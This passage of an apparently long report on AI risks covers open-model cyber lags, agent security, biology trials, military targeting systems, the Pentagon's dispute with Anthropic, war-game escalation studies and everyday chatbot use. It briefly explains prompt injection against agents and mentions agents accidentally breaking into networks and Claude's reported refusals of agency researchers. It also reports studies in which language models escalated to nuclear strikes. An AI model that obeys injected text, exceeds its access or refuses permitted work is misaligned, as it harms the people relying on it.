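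A lasting advantage therefore looks plausible for large software developers and organizations with good security teams, but unlikely for organizations that can't keep their systems up to date. These may be worse off for years even if the most widely used software becomes safer.

### How much time restricted access buys

Developers of closed models can monitor customers, block harmful requests and withdraw access. Once an open-weight model is public, anyone can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

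AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. At the February doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the longest tasks open-weight models can complete are between about a third and just over half the length of those the best closed models can complete.

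Kimi K3's results show that the lag depends on what counts as catching up. The model completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos first did so, but in only one attempt out of ten. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest closed models did so in about 20 cases. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

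If the lag holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, will arrive between January and April 2027, and one comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, will arrive between March and June. Haigh uses a slightly shorter lag of four to six months and also expects open models of this strength during 2027.

Defenders can't spend all of that time installing fixes. Suppose they need three months to find a flaw and prepare a fix, 10% of systems never get the fix, and each month half of the other systems that still lack it install it.

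| Lag before attackers get a comparable open model | Systems still unprotected |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% |
| 7 months | 16% |
| 10 months | 11% |

In this example, lengthening the lag from four months to seven protects another 39% of systems. Three more months protect only another 5%, because most of the remaining systems never get fixed. Extra time helps most when defenders already have access to the closed model and can install fixes quickly.

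Restricted access doesn't keep every attacker out even during that window. The group in Anthropic's espionage case used a closed model, but Anthropic could detect the group and ban its accounts. It couldn't have done that if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

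### Agents as new points of failure

An agent that handles invoices, answers customers or repairs software needs accounts and permissions. If it makes a serious mistake, or somebody takes control of it, it is already inside the network with a valid login. An outside attacker would have to work hard to get that access. The models in Zero Energy began with access to internal systems but no login.

Agents also read text from outsiders, such as emails, web pages and documents. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it can mistake part of a malicious message for an instruction. Human employees fall for deceptive messages too, but a trick that works on a model may work against every company that uses that model in the same way.

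Shared suppliers can turn many small failures into one large one. Suppose each of 100 clinics runs its own booking system, which fails on one day in 1,000. On average, one clinic has a failure every ten days, and its patients can use another clinic. If all 100 depend on one AI provider that also fails on one day in 1,000, each clinic is as reliable as before, but every failure closes all 100 at once. Conventional software already carries this risk. Pylas reports that British meat suppliers' refrigerators warmed up overnight after hacks on software that supermarkets across Europe use.

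Few organizations can fix security flaws within hours without automation, but a defensive agent that can change every system is also the most valuable one to attack. Organizations can limit each agent's permissions, require a person to approve irreversible actions, and keep a way to run essential services by hand. These precautions use up some of the time and money that agents save, so firms under competitive pressure have a reason to skip them.

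### Biological misuse

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out every step. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, and much of the skill comes from practice. A model that answers biology exam questions may therefore be far less useful to a beginner in the laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. Hong's team randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet, or the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed the core sequence of tasks: 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could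 produce.

The trial was too small for this null result to rule out a substantial effect. The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have made success much less likely or nearly three times as likely. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

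The results on individual tasks weakly suggest a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Combining the tasks, Hong's team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing the data, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more participants.

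The trial is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Developers had taken precautions before its results appeared. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI began treating its most capable agent as a High biological risk, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

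Anthropic reached a more serious conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It said in its technical report that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups, but hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment and the trial's result can both be right, because experts can recognize a wrong answer and already have the practical skills that beginners lack. However, the assessment is the developer's own judgment, and tests of knowledge and planning can't replace laboratory evidence.

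AISI's lag of four to seven months applies only to cyber capabilities, so it doesn't show when open-weight models will match Mythos 5 in biology. A delay would also give a different kind of protection in biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, while developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best.

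## AI in war

Armies have used computers to track targets for decades. AI can now do much more of the work between noticing a possible target and attacking it, and a few weapons can do all of it. How much people still decide varies by system, and governments often keep the details secret.

### From detection to attack

Armies divide an attack into steps in different ways, but most versions include these five:

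| Step | What AI can do | What people usually still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals | Where to send the sensors |
| Identify | Classify an object as a tank, or link a phone to a suspected fighter | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Rank | Put targets in order and suggest a weapon for each | What the operation is meant to achieve |
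| Approve | Estimate the damage and the number of civilians nearby | Whether the attack is lawful and worth its cost |
| Engage | Steer the weapon | When to launch and whether to call off the attack |

A decision-support system helps with the steps up to approval, but people decide whether to attack. A drone with terminal guidance steers itself over the last stretch towards a target its pilot picked. An autonomous weapon selects its own target after somebody activates it. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

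Autonomous weapons don't necessarily use AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives into the radar.

Speeding up the early steps of an attack puts pressure on human approval. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to detect, identify and rank a target, ten minutes to approve the attack and 30 minutes to carry it out. If AI cuts the first 40 minutes to four, the whole sequence takes 44 minutes instead of 80. Approval then takes up more than two thirds of the time before launch, up from a fifth, so it is an obvious place for a commander to save more time.

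### Maven and the planning staff

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts couldn't watch all the video that drones were recording. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The software company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors on one map and helps staff pass a target to a unit that can strike it.

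Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that US forces had used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the region, said people checked the software's suggestions at every step.

Maven can save a lot of labour. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using it could match, with about 20 people, the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But that comparison comes from exercises by the corps that helped develop the system, and it measures the number of targets rather than how many were correct. According to Bloomberg, soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures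 are several years old, and newer image models may do better.

Militaries have since added language models to these systems, which can now summarize intelligence reports, search documents and draft plans. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March, The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for the American campaign in Iran. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, but together they make it likely that a language model has helped with real targeting. They don't establish that it changed which targets people approved.

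### What a 20-second check can catch

The most serious allegations about decision-support systems concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people were to be militants. At its peak, Lavender had flagged about 37,000 Palestinians. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10% of the flags were wrong.

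The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It has acknowledged that another system, the Gospel, helps it produce targets faster. According to +972, the Gospel recommends buildings as targets. Outsiders haven't seen the records that would settle the dispute about Lavender.

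If +972's figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged, or 10%, were flagged wrongly. The number of people killed by mistake can't be read from this figure, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed people who were never on it. The 10% reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred cases. If that check used a random sample of 300, sampling error alone means the number of wrong flags could be between about 2,500 and 5,000.

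A system can make this many mistakes and still look accurate. If Lavender rated a million civilians and wrongly flagged 3,700, its error rate among them would be less than 0.4%. One flag in ten would still be wrong because the system rated so many more civilians than militants.

Confirming that a target is male catches only the women who were flagged by mistake. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrongly flagged people were women, the check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330, and the error rate on the list would fall from 10% to about 9%. A man who shares a name with a fighter, or who uses a phone that once belonged to one, would still be on the list. +972's sources described both kinds of mistake.

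A more careful check takes time. This table shows how long it would take to go through 37,000 people.

| Time per person | Total working time | Time for 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Half a day |
| 10 minutes | About 6,200 hours | 15 days |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 185 days |

A thorough review would therefore bring back much of the work that the software saved. Even two hours might not be enough if the reviewer sees only the data that led to the software's error. Reviewers also get used to agreeing, because the software is right about nine names in ten. Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer has the time, the independent evidence and the authority to refuse.

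### Drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine, AI has mattered most in small drones. A pilot wearing video goggles steers a cheap drone by radio and crashes it into the target. The enemy can jam the radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequency, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, even though 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets.

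Terminal guidance helps steer a drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot marks a target on the video, and a small computer on the drone compares one image with the next and steers to keep the target in the centre. The drone no longer needs the radio link to reach the target, but if the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian walks into view.

Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the American think tank CSIS, estimated that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At hypothetical prices, a $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit, and adding a $100 guidance computer that raises the rate to 75% cuts that to $800. But Bondar's figures don't come from a controlled trial, and RUSI's estimate implies that 20–40% of drones already got through without such help. If the rate started at 30%, hits per drone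 would rise 2.5-fold instead of fivefold.

Both sides now also get around jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. The cable adds weight and limits range, but a person keeps control until impact.

It is hard to establish how often weapons in use select targets entirely on their own. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel's report didn't show that the drone had selected and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer denied that it worked that way. According to activists cited in the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), armed drones able to strike independently have since appeared in some conflicts, but not on a wide scale.

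A drone that can follow a target may need only different software to choose one, since the same camera and computer can search for anything that looks like a tank. Investigators who find the wreckage may be unable to tell which program was running. Neither task needs a frontier model, so autonomous drones could spread even if progress in language models stopped.

### Why better targeting doesn't decide a war

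President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. He was talking about the race with China in general, but many people make the same claim about war.

An army needs weapons as well as targets. If it can fire 200 shells a day, a list of 1,000 targets is little better than a list of 500, unless the software also improves the choice of which to hit first. Watling and Reynolds found that drones work best with artillery, which drives enemy soldiers out of cover and suppresses enemy drone and jammer crews. Attack drones also need motors, batteries and explosives, whatever software they run.

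Buying new weapons takes time too. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had received only hundreds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Frudd reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which might speed up purchases.

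The enemy also adapts. Once an army learns that a drone's software recognizes tanks by their shape, its crews can add screens and netting or put out inflatable decoys. The side with the drones then has to collect new images and retrain the software. Commanders who have seen such a system fail in snow will reasonably want someone to check it, which takes more time.

These limits are evidence against the idea that today's AI can decide a war between large armies that both have it. They are weaker evidence about a much more capable AI that could design new weapons or disable an enemy's networks. Such an advantage might be decisive, but it depends on AI continuing to improve and on the other side failing to catch up.

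### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two later fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted it available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

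The word "lawful" matters because US law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change its own directives. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and responsibility as the military adopts AI, and Congress hasn't passed either. Anthropic's contract terms would have set a limit that the Pentagon couldn't lift on its own.

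When the negotiations broke down, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. He announced this at the end of February and made the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws. The designation bars the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, so it also affects contractors that use Claude in their military work.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

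Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The San Francisco judge held that a designation under the first law requires a hostile motive, which Anthropic didn't have. The appeals court held that the second law requires only a reasonable finding of risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the second law also requires malice.

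The government's main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the court found it sufficient that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

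An army has good reason to avoid software that might unexpectedly stop working in a battle. But when a contract rules out autonomous weapons from the start, planners know about the limit and can use something else. The Pentagon could also have ended its contract and bought from a competitor without restricting what its contractors use.

Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing on 20 October that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and supplied the reasons later, and that the ruling would discourage developers from setting any safety limits. They also cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos as a sign of what the Pentagon loses through the exclusion. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026,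 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Language models in simulated crises

Faster decisions can make a war harder to stop. If it takes 30 minutes to discover that an alarm was false, a government that responds after ten minutes will act before it finds out. If each side expects the other to act quickly, both have a reason to act first.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how language models behave in such crises. They had eight copies of a model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The copies could negotiate, build up their forces, impose sanctions or attack. The five models they tested are now long out of date. All five tended to escalate, often through arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training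 was the most violent.

Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 20 of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type for use on or near the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave the opponent what it wanted, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

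A president's advisers might behave differently from AI models in a war game. Nobody dies in a war game, and a model may treat it as only a game. Models' training data also includes many novels, strategy books and accounts of war games in which crises go nuclear, because crises that end quietly make less interesting stories. The game's designer decides which actions are available and what counts as winning. A real leader would hear from advisers who disagree, could wait or call the other side, and would have to live with the result.

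Payne's results depended heavily on the setup. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated much more readily when it faced a deadline. A military that tested it only in open-ended games would have underestimated how readily it escalates under a deadline. This is a good reason to distrust reassuring simulations as well as alarming ones.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models' behaviour changed with their instructions. The experts were also playing a game, so nobody knows how well even their choices predict decisions in a real crisis.

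Commanders who follow an AI's advice because they have no time to question it are a more likely danger than an AI that launches weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make. He adds that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

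### Nuclear weapons and the talks with China

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to start with so few missiles.

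AI could help warning systems compare data from more sensors and give leaders more time to think, but false alarms would still be much more common than attacks. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and a real attack comes on one day in a million. The system is right on 99.99% of days, but about 99 in 100 alarms are false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 10 in 11 would still be false. Developers would also have to rely on simulated attacks to train the AI, because there are almost no real ones.

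The United States and China have agreed in general terms that people should stay in control of military decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding that people would be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI wouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

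This understanding is weaker than the one from 2024. VOA notes that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent didn't define a major action, and even a person who approves a list of targets in 20 seconds would count as involved.

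A formal agreement would be hard to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program makes the decisions in a command centre. An inspector could examine the software, but its owner could replace it the next day.

In September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings and help both sides share ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The channel could be useful soon. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign military network by accident, as agents have broken into companies' networks, its owner will need a quick way to explain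 that it wasn't an attack.

Nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risk, but they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits. China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

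### The law and the Geneva conference

International humanitarian law already applies to weapons that use AI. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A program may be able to recognize a tank, but judging whether destroying it is worth the danger to a family next door is much harder, because the tank's military value depends on the commander's plan and may change within minutes.

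The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. The United States has long argued that existing law is enough and that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise. Precision saves lives when the target is right, but it doesn't protect someone the software has mistaken for a fighter.

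Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A drone whose pilot picks the target falls outside that description. So does a system that only recommends which people to attack, so rules based on the description might not cover the practices alleged in Gaza.

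The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. A majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Even Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, backed or was willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a draft text on AI weapons was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. the draft called on states only to "elaborate" an instrument, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also reports that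 states agreed to "elaborate" an accord without committing to binding rules. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the main opponents of a binding text.

The expert group now has two years to draw up an instrument and can recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to binding rules remained open. But Russia and the United States can still veto binding rules in 2028, and armies will keep buying drones in the meantime.

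States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, and the General Assembly doesn't need consensus. Governments took a similar route with landmines, banning them in a separate 1997 treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined.

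## AI in daily life

Most people who use AI go to a chatbot for everyday things such as help with homework, advice about a rash or companionship. Whether this helps them depends on how much they use it and what they would have done otherwise.

### How many people use AI, and how much

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million customers pay for it, according to OpenAI figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Growth has slowed. Weekly users rose 3.2-fold between October 2024 and October 2025, from 250 million to 800 million, but only 1.5-fold over the following year. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard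 każdego tygodnia* points out that monthly and weekly figures aren't comparable. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count misses.

In March 2026, about half of American adults had used an AI service in the past week, according to a survey of 2,021 people by Ipsos (2026) for Epoch AI. A third of those users had used AI on only one day, and 16% on six or seven. On their busiest day, 62% of users had used it for just one or two quick tasks, and 6%, or about 3% of all adults, had relied on it heavily.

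Since then, both the number of AI users in the United States and how often they use it have grown quickly. The share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. In a different panel, Edison Research's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) found that weekly use rose from 52% in February to 65% in May.

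The level of use is less certain than its direction. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put daily chatbot use at 24% in February, three times Ipsos's figure for near-daily use a month later. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report Q2 2026* (2026) found 21% using AI daily for personal activities in November 2025. People asked how often they use AI may describe a typical busy week, whereas Ipsos asked how many days they had used it in the past week. Small changes in wording also prevent comparison over time. The October wave in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) offers "5 or more days" as its highest answer, so it can't be used to continue the series that rose from 8% to 19%.

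People mostly use chatbots to look things up. In Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 adults, 42% used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. According to Pew's *Appendix* (2026), 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those over 64. Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern of use in records of actual conversations. They used software to classify about a million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

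Users tend to think chatbots help them. In a Pew survey, 30% of American adults said chatbots make them more productive, and 5% said the opposite. About as many said chatbots help their relationships (6%) as said they hurt them (7%). But programmers in a METR study thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so experiments are a better guide than users' own reports.

### Help that replaces practice

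Pupils learn to solve equations by trying, getting stuck and finding their mistakes. If a chatbot supplies the answers, they finish their homework without that practice. Their marks can therefore rise while they have the chatbot and fall when they no longer have it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affect learning with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Some classes practised mathematics with only their books and notes. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and a third group had a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, using solutions and common mistakes that teachers had supplied. During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% better. All of them then took an exam without help. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot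 scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, and didn't realize that they had learned less. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI.

The tutor's hints thus prevented the harm, but the huge advantage it gave students in practice didn't carry over to the exam either. The plain chatbot's answers were wrong about half the time, which may have added to the harm. Today's models rarely make mistakes at this level, though a chatbot that is always right is more tempting to copy from.

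Adults can lose practice in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

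Other trials found gains. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Their instructors had written the tutor's step-by-step solutions, and the students were tested straight after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered a month later. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang and colleagues gave human tutors suggestions from a language model. Among 1,800 schoolchildren, those whose tutors had this help were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the weaker tutors' pupils gained most.

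AI's effect on learning seems to depend on whether pupils still do the thinking themselves. A school can choose software that withholds answers, but its pupils can open an ordinary chatbot at home. These trials lasted from about an hour to a few months, so it is conjecture that a generation will grow up unable to write or calculate, or that every child will have an excellent private tutor.

### Advice for patients and skill among doctors

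More Americans are using AI for health information. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reports a poll by the health research organization KFF in which 29% of adults did so at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true answers from false ones.

In a large British trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, compared with about 47% in the control group. They were also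 no better than the control group at choosing where to seek help, such as between an ambulance and a visit to the doctor.

People in the trial left out important details, and the models offered several possibilities without making clear which mattered. Agents at work similarly fail when nobody gives them the context they need. The trial used invented problems and models that are now old, so newer models that ask better questions could do much better. But a high score on a medical exam isn't evidence that they would, because the models in the trial also scored well.

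AI may be more useful to people who already know what to look for. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians whose software checked their notes and warned of possible errors made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI helped run the study, and the software used its model. Recovery matters more than error rates, but patients whose clinicians had the software didn't recover significantly more often.

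Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

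This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres examined 74% more patients in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Detection with AI was also only 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the first period. Either the doctors' skill fell so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The second explanation looks at least as likely, because the software normally helps. Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomized trials and found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. However, many of the additional growths were small and might never have caused harm.

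### Company and loneliness

A chatbot is always available and never gets bored, so it could relieve loneliness, but it could also take time and effort away from friendships. Surveys can't separate these effects. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they had few friends.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), OpenAI and MIT studied 981 adults who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants received $100,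 and the researchers registered their research questions in advance.

The type of chatbot made little consistent difference. Having personal conversations left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than choosing their own topics. In the most widely quoted result, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none. Average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than people spend with products built for companionship.

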